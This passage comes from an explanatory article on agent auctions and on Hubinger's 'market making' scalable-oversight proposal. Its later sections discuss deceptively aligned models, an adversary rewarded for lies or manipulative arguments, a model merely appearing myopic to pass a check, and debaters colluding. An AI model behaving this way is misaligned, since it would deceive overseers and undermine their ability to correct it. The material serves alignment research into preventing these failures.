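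The PPO results give some idea of how much depends on training. The agents, assessor and auction were the same, yet success on News Market fell from 73.4% to 40.0%, worse than the single untrained agent. PPO agents also averaged only 1.85 steps per task, against 3.12 with Mirror Descent, so the sales agents were probably answering too early. They were still right 40% of the time, which suggests that many of the questions did not need a long chain of searches.

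PPO did better on Omni-MATH, a set of competition-level mathematics problems. Generators bid to write a solution, verifiers bid to check it and refiners bid to correct it. After the first stage, they also had to outbid a "submitter", which would hand in the current answer, so work continued only when some agent valued it more than stopping.

| Method | Accuracy | Corrections per problem |
|---|---|---|
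| First answer | 69.2% | 0 |
| Always correct once | 70.5% | 1 |
| Always correct twice | 71.8% | 2 |
| Prompted controller | 72.6% | 0.24 |
| Auction | 74.8% | 0.28 |

This is a better test because all the methods used the same model and the market had not trained on the problems. The auction's lead over the prompted controller was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the controller had not been trained for the task. It was a language model instructed to read the reviewer's comments and reply "refine" or "finish". The experiment shows that trained bidders can decide when to stop better than an untrained controller. A controller trained on the same problems as the bidders might have closed the 2.2-point gap. Counting only corrections also leaves out the compute the assessor used.

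### How much value bid shading can lose

A drawback of choosing first-price auctions is that agents shade their bids, offering less than a task is worth to them, which can send work to the wrong agent. Suppose a task is worth 10 credits to agent A and 7 to agent B. A expects little competition and bids 5, while B bids 6. B wins, so the task yields 7 credits of value instead of 10.

In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, six members of the same team (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studied how much value can be lost in single auctions where agents bid to answer a user's prompt. The "price of anarchy" is the value the auction produces in its worst equilibrium, as a share of what it would produce if the best agent always won. In the example, that share would be 70%.

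For first-price auctions in general, the share is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The standard proof starts with the agent that values a prompt most, say at 10 credits. It could choose its bid at random between 0 and 6.32, with each bid *b* having probability density 1/(10 − *b*). A winning bid of *b* earns 10 − *b*, which cancels the denominator of the density, so the agent's average profit is 6.32 minus the highest rival bid (or zero, if that is higher). In equilibrium the agent must do at least this well, or it would switch to the random bid. The winner pays at least the highest rival bid, so the agents' profits and the seller's income, which together equal the prompt's value to the winner, add up to at least 6.32.

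The guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e², about 86.5%, if the agents' values are independent, so that one agent's value reveals nothing about another's. Language models' values are not independent across all prompts, because a hard prompt is usually hard for all of them. The values may be nearly independent once every bidder knows the kind of prompt, and Trivedi and colleagues prove that the guarantee then weakens only gradually.

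Strong rivals also help. If the second-best agent's value is always at least a fraction α of the expected best value, then

*share kept* ≥ 63.2% + 36.8% × α.

When α is one half, the guarantee is about 82%. Competition from the rival keeps the winning bid at or above half the expected best value, so that half is guaranteed, and the general result guarantees 63% of the other half.

If two models reach 90% of the expected best value on only 90% of prompts, rather than all of them, the formula Trivedi and colleagues derive for unreliable rivals gives a guarantee no higher than the original 63%. The guarantee rises to 74% with four such models and 84% with sixteen.

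### Simulations with 110 models

These guarantees cover the worst case, and simulated auctions did much better. Trivedi and colleagues used EmbedLLM, a collection of more than 30,000 prompts with scored answers from 112 models, 110 of them usable. They estimated a model's chance of answering a prompt correctly from its results on the 16 most similar prompts, then subtracted a cost that depended on the model's size. Each bidder knew its own value and which of 20 broad types the prompt was, but not its rivals' values.

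| Way of choosing a model | Share of best possible value |
|---|---|
| First-price auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% |
| First-price auction, deliberately bad equilibrium | 98.8% |
| Best model for each type of prompt | 89.4% |
| Best single model | 78.1% |
| Random model | 54.2% |

The auction beat the simple router, which sent each type of prompt to one model, because its bidders had an estimate for each individual prompt. All these estimates came from one shared set of past results, and a central router using them would have chosen the best model every time, scoring 100% by definition. The simulations are good evidence that bid shading does little harm when many models compete, but they do not show that an auction is better than a router with the same estimates. They also do not test what happens when models misjudge their own performance, because every bidder acts on exactly the estimate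 that the simulation uses to measure value.

In smaller markets, the results depended more on which models were competing. With four similar general-purpose models, the winner bid about 12% below its value on average, and the auction lost 0.4% of the possible value in the deliberately bad equilibrium. When one strong general model faced three weaker ones, the winner bid 29% below its value and the loss rose to 5.1%. With two general models and two weak ones, the loss was only 0.8%.

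A platform can create such a rival itself by entering its own model, announcing what each prompt is worth to it and bidding that amount. The same formula then applies, except that the platform's model only has to reach the fraction α on average, rather than on every prompt. A platform could presumably do something similar for a lone buyer in a resale market by offering to take over the half-finished task at a fair price, provided it had a model that could finish the work.

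Shading matters more in a chain than in the single auctions Trivedi and colleagues analysed. In a single auction, a low winning bid leaves more money with the winner, and no value is lost if the right agent wins. In a chain, that bid is the previous agent's income. Suppose five agents work on a task with a $1 reward, and the last four have no costs but each bid 90% of what the task is worth to them. The second agent then bids only 66 cents, so the first agent would refuse work that cost 70 cents, even though the result would eventually be worth $1.

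### Subcontracting instead of resale

In a subcontracting market, an agent knows what it will be paid for a task before it pays others to help, whereas an agent in a resale market pays for the task before it knows what the next buyer will offer. A buyer announces a job, agents bid to do it, and the winner can hold further auctions for parts of the work. For example, a contractor that has won a 50-credit programming job might write the code itself at a cost of 25 credits and pay another agent 8 credits to test it.

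*Markets, not planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes auctions of this kind for language models. It uses the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, a generalisation of Vickrey's second-price rule that pays a contractor according to how much its participation benefits everyone else. For a single job, the payment equals the second-lowest offer. Trivedi and colleagues object that such auctions are vulnerable to collusion and require bidders to trust the auctioneer.

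Gemp and colleagues also note that, unlike in their own market, one central model estimates the value of the work and the contractors estimate only their costs. This avoids relying on agents' confidence in their own success, but the contractors still have to forecast their costs, which language models also do badly.

*Dispersed Knowledge, Decentralized Decisions*, a poster by Haoyang Li, Songwei Li, Xiao Liu and colleagues, presents what seems to be an earlier version of the design. For each job, a language model chooses a contractor by weighing price against reputation. The contractor then decides which parts of the job to do itself and which to put out to tender.

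The design also includes "patents", which let an agent that has completed a job publish its solution and set a price for using it. An agent that wins a related job can then buy a one-time licence. This pays agents to share knowledge they would otherwise have reason to keep from competitors. In simulations, patents lowered the total cost of the work, and specialists accumulated money faster than other agents.

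The market also completed a larger share of jobs than a central planner did. Li and colleagues conclude that prices handled the scattered information well. However, the winning version also had subcontracting and patents, so its higher success rate could have come from reusing earlier solutions, which a planner could also do.

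## Hubinger's proposal to predict a judge's final view

In the markets described so far, agents pay for resources or work. *AI safety via market making* (2020), by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, proposes using a market only to represent a belief. This market involves no money. The "price" is one model's prediction, and the "profit" is the reward that another model gets in training for changing that prediction.

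Hubinger's proposal is a method of scalable oversight. Suppose an engineer must judge whether a software patch is safe. Her first impression may be poor, but she would probably judge better after a week with someone pointing out every strength and weakness. The method trains a model to predict the view she would hold after that week, so that she could have the prediction on the first day.

### The training loop

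The scheme involves a human judge, H, and two models. M (for "market") predicts H's final view, and Adv (for "adversary") writes arguments. Training on a yes-or-no question goes through these steps:

1. M reads the question and predicts the probability that H will finally give to "yes".
2. Adv writes an argument that should change M's prediction as much as possible. It can put other questions to M while preparing the argument.
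3. M reads the new argument and predicts again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the predictions stop changing or the loop reaches a set number of rounds.
4. H reads all the arguments and states a final probability.

Each step then gives both models a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. If *p*ₜ is M's prediction at step *t* and *h* is H's final view, the losses are

*M's loss* = −*h* ln(*p*ₜ) − (1 − *h*) ln(1 − *p*ₜ)

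*Adv's loss* = −|*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ|

M's loss is smallest when *p*ₜ equals *h*, so M does best by predicting H's final view from the start rather than the view H would hold after the arguments so far. Adv's reward is the size of the change in M's prediction, in either direction. M makes no further prediction after the last argument, so H's final view can be used instead to calculate Adv's reward for that argument.

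Suppose M starts at 0.5 on whether the patch is safe. Adv points out that the patch blocks the known attack, and M moves to 0.8. Adv then shows that a similar attack still works under some settings, and M moves to 0.6. A third argument changes nothing, and H's final view is 0.6.

| M's prediction | M's loss | Next figure | Adv's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
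| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.6 (H's final view) | 0 |

M's loss cannot fall below 0.67 here, because H ends up unsure. The prediction of 0.8 has the highest loss, because M gave the favourable argument too much weight when a rebuttal was still to come. After training on many such questions, M should learn to allow for rebuttals before Adv makes them. Ideally, it would answer 0.6 before reading any arguments.

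After training, the developers discard Adv and deploy M to answer questions. Adv gets no reward for an argument that M has learned to expect, so Adv's task keeps changing, and Hubinger thought Adv would not be very useful by the end of training.

### Trading on an event you can change

The market analogy starts with a trader who can influence the event that people are betting on. Suppose a "yes" contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents, and the trader can raise the event's probability to 80%. If the trader buys 20 contracts for $10 before doing so, the contracts will pay out $16 on average, for a profit of $6.

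If the price is *p*, the trader has a budget *B*, and the trader's action changes the probability to *q*, the best available bet has

*expected payout* = *B* × max(*q*/*p*, (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The two terms cover buying "yes" and buying "no". Either way, the profit grows in proportion to the distance between *p* and *q*, so the trader should look for the action that moves the probability furthest. Adv's reward creates the same incentive, with arguments in place of actions and H's final view in place of the event.

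Adv's reward only approximates the trader's profit, because the trader's profit per point of movement depends on the direction. When a "yes" contract costs 80 cents, $10 buys 12.5 "yes" contracts or 50 "no" contracts. Lowering the probability to 70% would earn the trader $5, and raising it to 100% would earn $2.50. Adv, however, would earn twice as much for the rise as for the fall. Hubinger mentions this difference but leaves it out of Adv's loss, which simplifies Adv's reward and does not affect the main argument.

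If the price is stable, there is probably no argument left that would move it much. Suppose the price is 60 cents, but somebody has an argument that would raise the probability to 90%. That person could buy contracts at 60 cents, present the argument and expect 90 cents from each. Other traders who saw this coming would buy too, and the price would rise until the opportunity disappeared.

In this analogy, Adv is the trader and M is the market maker. The conclusion depends on Adv being able to find the argument if it exists, and on the loop running until M's predictions settle. A loop stopped after five rounds could end just before an important objection.

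### A forecast of an opinion

M's score depends only on what H ends up thinking, unlike the payout in an ordinary prediction market, which depends on what actually happens. If H would end up thinking the patch is 60% likely to be safe, the correct prediction is 0.6, even if the patch is certain to fail.

Training would penalize M for a more truthful answer. Suppose M correctly determined that the patch would fail and gave a probability of 0.01 that it was safe. With H's final view at 0.6, M's loss would be 2.77, about four times the loss for predicting 0.6. The more truthful answer would lower M's loss only if arguments could convince H that it was right.

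A prediction of 0.6 is also ambiguous. H might be sure to end up at 0.6, or equally likely to end up at 0.9 or 0.3, depending on which arguments prove persuasive. M minimizes its average loss by predicting 0.6 in both cases. An engineer would probably want to know whether the evidence is mixed or her own reaction is hard to predict, but she cannot tell from the number.

An important advantage of predicting an opinion is that M can be trained without anyone knowing the right answer. A prediction market on whether a new law will be good for the country could never pay out, because no event settles the question. H can still state a view after hearing the arguments, which gives M a target to predict. Hubinger describes this target as a kind of reflective equilibrium, philosophers' term for a view a person would keep after fully thinking it through.

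Paul Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers* (2014) had already proposed betting on a judge's opinion. Alice and Bob disagree about a question and bet on what Judy would conclude if she heard their arguments. If one of them refuses to bet, Judy can settle the matter without spending any time on it. If both accept, she listens and decides who wins. Hubinger's scheme also saves the judge time by forecasting her conclusion, but a single trained model makes the forecast, so it needs no new bets for each question.

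### Buying the truth from a liar

While working on the proposal, Hubinger noticed that it resembled an older one by the researcher Katja Grace. Her post *How to buy a truth from a liar* considers a buyer who needs the answer to a yes-or-no question from an expert she doesn't trust. The buyer can check that each piece of evidence is real, but the expert chooses which pieces to show her and could probably make a case for either side. She can't pay only for a true answer, because she doesn't know which answer is true.

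Grace's solution is to pay the expert every time the buyer changes her mind within a fixed period. Suppose each change is worth $100, and all the evidence together would convince her that the answer is yes. If she currently believes the answer is no, the expert can earn another $100 by showing her the rest of the evidence. So an expert who wants as much money as possible will never stop while she believes the answer is no. She should reach the conclusion that all the evidence would support, even if she doesn't see all of it.

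Paying for every change matters because a single payment can reward half-truths. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) give an example in which a buyer initially gives an event a 10% chance. A persuasive claim raises her estimate to 40%, but the claim with its proper context raises it only to 20%. A seller paid once, based on how useful the information looks when the buyer reads it, does best by leaving out the context. If the buyer pays for each change in her estimate, the seller can present the claim and then earn more by adding the context.

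In Grace's scheme, the buyer could cheat by listening to the evidence and never admitting that she had changed her mind. Grace suggests that the buyer commit in advance to act on her stated belief when the period ends, or to bet on it. A buyer who hid a change of mind would then have to act or bet on a belief she thought was wrong. Hubinger's version avoids this problem because the training program calculates Adv's reward directly from M's predictions.

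Grace also thought her scheme would work for questions about what someone ought to do, even if the expert did not share or understand the buyer's values. The expert only has to know what would change the buyer's mind.

### When drip-feeding pays

According to Hubinger, Christiano eventually concluded that Grace's scheme would not work because an expert who thinks ahead could earn the most by breaking the evidence into tiny pieces. Whether this strategy would also work for Adv depends on the order of the pieces.

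Suppose Adv has four documents, two supporting a "yes" and two opposing it, and M initially gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. Each supporting document triples the odds of a "yes", and each opposing one divides them by three. For simplicity, assume that M's predictions depend only on the evidence it has read.

| How Adv presents the documents | M's predictions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 |
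| Both supporting, then both opposing | 0.5 → 0.9 → 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The same order, one at a time | 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.9 → 0.75 → 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Alternating, one at a time | 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.5 | 1.0 |

Adv gains nothing by splitting evidence that points in one direction. It earns 0.4 for presenting the two supporting documents together, or 0.25 and then 0.15 for presenting them separately. Alternating supporting and opposing evidence raises the total, because a document changes M's prediction most when that prediction is close to 0.5, and alternating keeps it there. The incentive to alternate is stronger under Grace's rule, because she pays the same amount for every change of mind, however small the evidence behind it.

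If Adv maximizes only its current reward, it has no reason to alternate single documents. It presents both supporting documents at once, because a reward of 0.4 is better than 0.25, and then both opposing ones, so H has seen all the evidence after two rounds. An Adv that planned ahead would take four rounds. If the loop stopped after three, H would give a final view of 0.75 without having read one of the opposing documents, and M would learn to predict that half-informed view.

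These totals describe an early stage of training. A fully trained M would expect the remaining documents and stay near 0.5 throughout.

### Why Hubinger wanted myopia anyway

Adv must therefore be myopic, optimizing only for the current step, as Chang and colleagues also required of their bidders. Hubinger saw this requirement as an advantage of his scheme.

His reason is the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model with aims of its own behaves well during training so that developers will deploy it, then pursues those aims. Such a model gives up something now to get something later, so a model that never makes this trade would seem to have no motive for this deception.

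*Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), a post that Hubinger co-wrote, illustrates myopia with a button. Pressing it earns an agent 1 point in the current episode (one complete run of a task) but loses it 10 points in the next. A myopic agent always presses the button. An agent that doesn't press it is looking beyond the current episode, and the same foresight could lead it to deceive its developers.

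Hubinger argues that almost every approach to training safe AI needs some kind of myopia, but that the kind debate needs is harder to check. A debater has to plan several turns ahead, since it may have to defend its claims later, but it must not plan beyond the end of the debate. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) points out that debaters who cared about future debates could cooperate with each other, as people do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, instead of exposing each other's errors. To check this kind of myopia, developers would have to look inside the model and determine exactly where its planning stops.

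In market making, neither model's task requires planning beyond the current step, so developers would only have to detect whether such planning exists at all. Hubinger expected this to be considerably easier. That seems plausible, but it depended on tools for inspecting models, and those tools did not yet exist in the form he needed.

Training a model on immediate rewards also does not guarantee that it will be myopic. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes between myopic training, which developers control, and myopic thinking, which they want to produce. A model might even leave the button unpressed without caring about the future. If it reasons that earlier versions of itself make the same choice it does, then pressing means gaining 1 point but losing 10 from the previous version's press. Not pressing avoids both, leaving it 9 points better off in the current episode. A model could use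 similar reasoning to justify deceiving its developers.

Myopia also does not prevent harmful behavior that earns an immediate reward. If a misleading or manipulative argument changes M's prediction, Adv gets its reward in the same step, as it would for an honest argument.

*From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which adapts market making to groups of language models, uses "myopic" in a different sense from Hubinger's. It describes its myopic agents as blind to past information. Hubinger's models read all the earlier arguments, and their myopia concerns future rewards.

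### Open-ended answers

A model that only gives probabilities for yes-or-no questions has limited use, especially if it cannot explain its answers and some of them are wrong. Hubinger therefore extends the scheme to questions that H answers in writing. M assigns a probability to every possible answer, which language models can already do by assigning a probability to each next word. M's loss is −ln(*P*), where *P* is the probability M gave to H's final answer.

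Adv's reward becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of M's new prediction from its old one:

*reward* = Σ *new probability* × ln(*new probability* / *old probability*),

where Σ means adding this up over all the possible answers.

Suppose H has to say what caused a computer failure. M assigns a probability of 0.5 to a faulty disk, 0.3 to a bad update and 0.2 to an attack. Adv then points out that the failure began minutes after an update, and M's probabilities change to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Adv's reward is 0.55. If H finally blames the update, M's loss is 1.20 for the earlier prediction and 0.22 for the later one.

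The KL divergence measures how much better the new prediction should score than the old one, on average, if the new one is right. A trader who believed the new prediction would expect to earn this same amount in Hanson's market with logarithmic scoring by moving the price from the old prediction to the new one. The open-ended version is therefore closer to a real market than the yes-or-no version.

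This rule also weakens the incentive to release evidence in small pieces. Adv would earn 0.88 from the four documents if it presented both supporting ones and then both opposing ones, but only 0.55 if it alternated. Tiny pieces would earn almost nothing, because halving a small change in the prediction cuts the reward to about a quarter. The order of the evidence still matters, because Adv could gain by holding back opposing evidence for a later round.

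### Letting Adv question its earlier self

Adv can earn a reward by lying if the lie changes M's prediction. Hubinger's remedy adapts cross-examination, an idea from OpenAI's late-2019 debate research that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. In market making, each argument would come with a copy of Adv saved when it wrote the argument. At the next step, Adv could question this copy or inspect its internal workings with any available tools.

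Suppose Adv falsely states that the software patch passed an independent test, and M's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.8. At the next step, Adv asks the saved copy who ran the test and when, and gets contradictory answers. Adv shows the answers to H, who should then disregard the test. M's prediction returns to 0.5, and Adv earns 0.3 for exposing the lie.

Adv also earned 0.3 for telling the lie, so cross-examination doesn't discourage lying immediately. The incentive disappears only once M has learned that H will hear about the deception before the end. M then stops reacting to such claims, so they earn Adv nothing. This works only for lies that Adv can expose. If questioning rarely uncovers a certain kind of lie, M will learn that H tends to believe it, and Adv can keep using it.

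### Using M to check both models

Cross-examination does not reveal whether M itself is becoming deceptive, which is a bigger concern because M is the model people will use. Hubinger proposes that H estimate, with M's help, the probability that M is not myopic. The training program adds this probability to M's loss, so an estimate of 30% adds 0.3. H makes the same kind of estimate for Adv.

M would not be much help unless its training included many questions about the inner workings of models. Hubinger hoped that M would become a better assistant as its predictions improved, so that the check would grow stronger along with the model it was checking.

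An obvious weakness is that M helps to judge itself. If M had already become deceptive, it could give H misleading advice, so the check has to catch deception as it begins to develop. Hubinger proposed penalizing M at the first sign that it was planning ahead. But the penalty depends on what H believes about M, so training could lower it by making M myopic or by making M only appear myopic. Telling these apart would require good tools for inspecting M's internal workings. When a commenter asked how to train a model with the right kind of myopia, Hubinger replied that whether his combination of checks would work was "still pretty unknown".

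M could also fail to be myopic in a less obvious way. Its prediction affects which argument Adv writes next, and so can affect H's final view. If M took this into account, it might choose predictions that led H towards a view that was easy to forecast. Hubinger wanted M to ignore the effects of its own predictions, so this risk is another reason to check M.

### The case for preferring it to debate

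The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) classifies market making as a variant of debate. Hubinger also presented it as based on debate, and gave several reasons why it might work better than debate.

One advantage over debate is that Adv can argue for any answer that would change M's prediction, so M should end up predicting the view H would hold after hearing the best arguments for all of them. A debate covers only two positions. If two models argue about whether a disk or an update caused a computer failure, the judge may never hear the case that an attack caused it. This advantage largely disappears on yes-or-no questions, where two debaters can cover both answers. Hubinger thought the result would probably be better than debate's, but he said in a reply to a comment that he did not believe this very strongly.

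Hubinger considered per-step myopia the most important difference from debate for preventing deception. He also liked having M as an overseer separate from the model making the arguments, though he acknowledged that developers could add an overseer to debate too.

Market making requires developers to keep two different models from becoming deceptive, while a debate can use two copies of one model. It also shares debate's most basic weakness, which is that H may find some false arguments more convincing than any true ones, in which case M would correctly predict a mistaken opinion.

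Like debate, market making produces a system that answers questions and does not act in the world. Hubinger thought this would be enough if the main uses of advanced AI were intellectual, such as advising chief executives or helping AI researchers. He expected developers could train both models by fine-tuning existing language models, but he had run no experiments. Commenters soon questioned whether the training would produce the result he intended.

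## Whether market making would settle on true answers

Most of the early argument about market making took place in the comments on *AI safety via market making*. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, liked the idea of looking for the point where a person stops changing their mind. But he doubted that the method could answer questions as hard as those debate can answer, or that its training would settle on true answers. Hubinger replied to both objections. Other commenters asked whether a settled opinion is always worth predicting.

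### How much H can check

H has no reason to trust Adv, so an argument should count only if H can check it. Shah concluded that M would learn, at best, to predict what H would believe after reading the most relevant arguments that fit in the transcript H sees. The result would probably be worse, because Adv looks for persuasive arguments rather than relevant ones.

The judge in a debate has an easier task, which is only to decide which of two debaters is right. Shah's example is a judge who can add just two numbers at a time and needs the sum of a long list. Suppose the list has 1,024 numbers and a dishonest debater gives a false total. The honest debater asks the dishonest one for the sum of each half. If the two sums don't add up to the false total, the judge can see the mismatch. Otherwise, at least one of them is wrong, and the honest debater picks a half with a wrong sum and asks for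 the sums of its two halves. After ten halvings, the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can look up.

In market making, Adv could also state the sum of half the list, but H couldn't verify it. H would need to see all 1,023 additions. For a list of *N* numbers, debate takes about log *N* steps and market making about *N*.

Shah compared the two methods with two classes of problem from computer science. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Sudoku is an example, since a completed grid is easy to check even if it was hard to find. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is working out which player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. A list of good moves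 doesn't prove that a player can win, because the opponent might reply differently at every turn, so a full proof may have to cover an exponential number of games.

Irving and colleagues showed that a debate between perfect players can answer any question in PSPACE, even if the judge can only make quick checks, because the judge only has to see who wins one game. In market making, H would need to see the full proof, so Shah thought the method could answer only questions in NP. Market making would answer fewer questions than debate if their transcripts were the same length, and would take more resources to train if its transcripts were much longer.

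A judge may not need to read a whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the fewest bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and argues that debate needs little human oversight by this measure.

### Letting arguments cite M

Hubinger replied that Adv could cite M's answers to smaller questions in its arguments. Adv could originally see only M's prediction on the question at hand, so he changed the procedure to allow this.

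In his solution to the adding problem, H accepts just two kinds of argument. If a list contains one number, Adv may point out that this number is the sum. If it contains more, Adv may cite M's answers for the two halves and add them together. For the list 3, 5, 2, 7, this works as follows:

| List | Argument H accepts | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The list has only one number | 3 |
| 3, 5 | M's answers for the halves are 3 and 5 | 8 |
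| 2, 7 | M's answers for the halves are 2 and 7 | 9 |
| 3, 5, 2, 7 | M's answers for the halves are 8 and 9 | 17 |

Suppose M predicts that H will give 4 as the sum of the one-number list. Adv can earn a reward by pointing out that the number is 3, and H accepts no other argument, so M's loss stays high until it predicts 3. Once M is right about single numbers, the only argument H will accept about 3 and 5 leads to 8, so Adv could gain by changing any other prediction. The same reasoning gives 9 for the other pair. For the full list, Adv cites 8 and 9, H checks the addition, and 17 is the only prediction that Adv cannot change.

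This is a proof by induction. If M is right about all lists up to a given length, it must also be right about lists one item longer. H adds only once however long the list is, so market making would need even fewer steps than debate.

Shah objected that H would now be trusting answers it cannot check, from a model still in training. Suppose M wrongly gives the sum of 2 and 7 as 10, in a longer sum where the rest correctly adds up to 8. Adv cites 8 and 10, H accepts 18, and training then penalises M for predicting the correct answer, 17. Another commenter pointed out that longer chains are more likely to contain such a mistake. Hubinger's proof doesn't address this, because it describes the result of unlimited training. He suggested that training could sometimes run the whole procedure on the smaller questions that an argument cites, which would give M a chance to correct its answers to them.

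### When citations run in circles

Mistakes about sums can be corrected starting with the shortest lists, because half a list is always shorter than the whole. Shah was mainly concerned about questions with no such order. M might justify 8 − 5 = 2 by citing its answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify 2 + 5 = 8 by citing its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. Both answers are false, but each follows from the other. Anyone can spot the error here, but H could miss it in equations too long to check directly.

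Similar circular reasoning could arise outside arithmetic, between two questions where neither is clearly the smaller one. For example, M might rate a software patch as safe because its author is reliable, and rate the author as reliable because her patches are safe.

Hubinger answered that, for any question a computer can answer, H could in theory insist on arguments that always lead to smaller questions. Shah said that people wouldn't manage this in practice, and compared it to the claim that a person could in theory write down a perfect reward for everything they want. Hubinger also thought it plausible that some other argument would always break the circle. Shah had raised this possibility himself, saying that there are usually many ways to argue for the truth and that M would have to be wrong about all of them in matching ways. Both wanted to see experiments.

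Debaters can argue in circles too, but Shah thought debate had a better defence because the transcript shows a whole path through the argument, so the other debater can point out that it has returned to its starting point. This fails if the circle is longer than the debate. One commenter proposed taking away part of a debater's score each time they ask to examine a claim further. A debater who kept asking without reaching anything the judge could check would then lose.

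### What Hubinger proved

Hubinger extended the adding example into more general proofs in July 2020. His follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, lists the class of problems that each method can reach:

| Method | Class | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | Solvable with modest memory |
| Market making | EXP | Solvable in an exponential number of steps |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Checkable in an exponential number of steps |
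| Market making with pointers | R | Solvable by a computer with unlimited time and memory |

In the proof for market making, H checks an enormous calculation one small piece at a time. H could never read through a calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but each step's number has at most 31 digits, so H and Adv can ask M what the computer's memory held at a given place after a given step. The answer depends on a few facts about the previous step, which Adv can cite from M. Pointers, which are references to texts too long for H to read in full, remove the remaining limit on the size of the calculation.

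These proofs make strong assumptions. H must solve every problem a computer can solve quickly, including adding up a trillion numbers. M must have unlimited ability and have reached the lowest possible loss. H must also follow a strategy designed for the problem and ignore every other argument, however convincing. With pointers, the models also need unlimited storage. The proofs therefore show that a suitable strategy for H exists, but not that ordinary judges would find it or that training would lead M to the right answers.

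These results also don't show that market making is better than its rivals, because each gives only a minimum for what a method can solve. Within a week, Hubinger had raised his result for another method, amplification, from PSPACE to EXP by reusing the proof for market making. In amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model on parts of a question. One commenter thought that debate could reach R too if it could rely on correct answers to smaller questions. Hubinger replied that he had tried to prove something similar and failed, because the guarantee for debate covers only arguments short enough for a human to judge.

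### An adversary that keeps M guessing

Even if H could check everything, M might not settle on the truth. Adv is rewarded only when M's prediction changes, so it gets nothing if M is right from the start. Shah thought Adv could get more reward by making its arguments unpredictable.

His example uses coins. Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins show heads and the loop has ten rounds (these numbers are invented). M and Adv can see every coin. H sees only the coins that Adv reveals, one per round, and counts each of the others as half a head, so H starts with an estimate of 500 heads.

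If Adv reveals ten coins at random, H will see six heads on average and finish with an estimate of 6 + 495 = 501. M does best by predicting 501, although it can see 600 heads. Each head revealed then raises the prediction by about 0.4 and each tail lowers it by about 0.6, so Adv earns something in every round. Adv would earn slightly more, 0.5 per round, by revealing heads and tails equally often. M would then predict 500 whether the true number of heads was 300 or 700.

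Ten rounds are too few to show H 1,000 coins, so the limited transcript is part of the problem. Shah suspected that even with enough rounds, Adv would sometimes reveal nothing, leaving M unsure what H would see and letting Adv keep earning rewards.

Hubinger replied that such an Adv is not myopic in the sense he meant, because it chooses its arguments partly for the effect its habits have had on M's training. A properly myopic Adv would take M as it is and choose whatever argument changes M's prediction most in the current step.

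Shah asked how anyone would train such a model, and Hubinger acknowledged that immediate rewards alone would not guarantee one. Shah guessed that M would not learn to report the true number of heads even with unlimited data and computation. He also pointed out that the training is hard to analyse because it is neither an ordinary two-player game nor a standard learning problem. Adv is supposed to optimize only for the current step, yet its arguments determine its situation in the next one.

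An example with a single coin suggests that even the myopia Hubinger wanted would not quite be enough to make M settle on the true answer. Suppose the coin shows heads and the loop has one round. H's final answer is 1 if Adv reveals the coin and 0.5 if it doesn't. If M predicts 1, Adv gets no reward for revealing the coin and 0.5 for staying silent, so an Adv that treats M's prediction as fixed will stay silent. But if M learns to predict 0.5, revealing the coin becomes the better choice. The only stable prediction is 0.75, with Adv revealing the coin half the time.

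If the loop always runs to its full length, adding rounds raises the stable prediction, to 0.875 with two rounds and 0.9995 with ten. Hubinger's kind of myopia could therefore leave only a tiny error when the important facts fit easily into the loop. Training might still circle the stable point without reaching it, as prices did in Scarf's economy.

This objection applies much less to debate. What one debater wins the other loses, and Shah thought one could prove that training debaters against each other leads to an equilibrium. But an equilibrium need not be truthful, and both methods depend on what the judge finds convincing.

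### Falsehoods that stay persuasive

Hubinger's strategy for adding numbers works only if H ignores all other arguments, and Shah doubted that H would. Suppose Adv gives H the argument that two numbers picked at random from the 100 were 20 and 30, so the sum should be about 100 × 25 = 2,500. In fact, Adv selected two of the largest numbers, and the true sum is about 1,000. Adv has an incentive to use this argument if it moves H's answer even slightly.

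Hubinger replied that a temporary success would not matter in the long run, because if another argument would change H's mind back, M should learn to expect it and stop reacting to the story. He added that cross-examination might also expose the lie. Shah answered that the correction has to fit in the transcript along with everything else. Hubinger thought that Adv could get around this limit by citing M's prediction of whether H should believe the story. Shah agreed that this would work if H trusted M and the training went as intended, but he doubted both.

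A false argument that survives every correction is a more serious problem, and Hubinger accepted that it affects both market making and debate. Better training would only make M predict the human's mistaken view more accurately.

Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors, describes debate and amplification as shortcuts for evaluating an enormous tree of human judgements. If people are biased in a consistent direction, the full tree may give the wrong answer, and the shortcut will reproduce it however well the training works. He is particularly concerned about organisations that plan to use scalable oversight to check AI-generated safety research, because people tend to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work. The same bias would be a problem in market making, since M would learn to predict the judge's optimism. Irving thinks it may be possible to design methods that tolerate some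 kinds of consistent error.

### Arguments that stop H from reading on

M's predictions can also stop changing because H has stopped considering the evidence. A commenter named Ofer imagined that Adv's first message might manipulate H into adopting an extreme view and ignoring everything that followed. Adv would earn a large reward for that message. No later argument could change H's view, so M's prediction would stay the same and the loop would end. Ofer later added that debate seems to have this problem too, since a debater could try to manipulate the judge.

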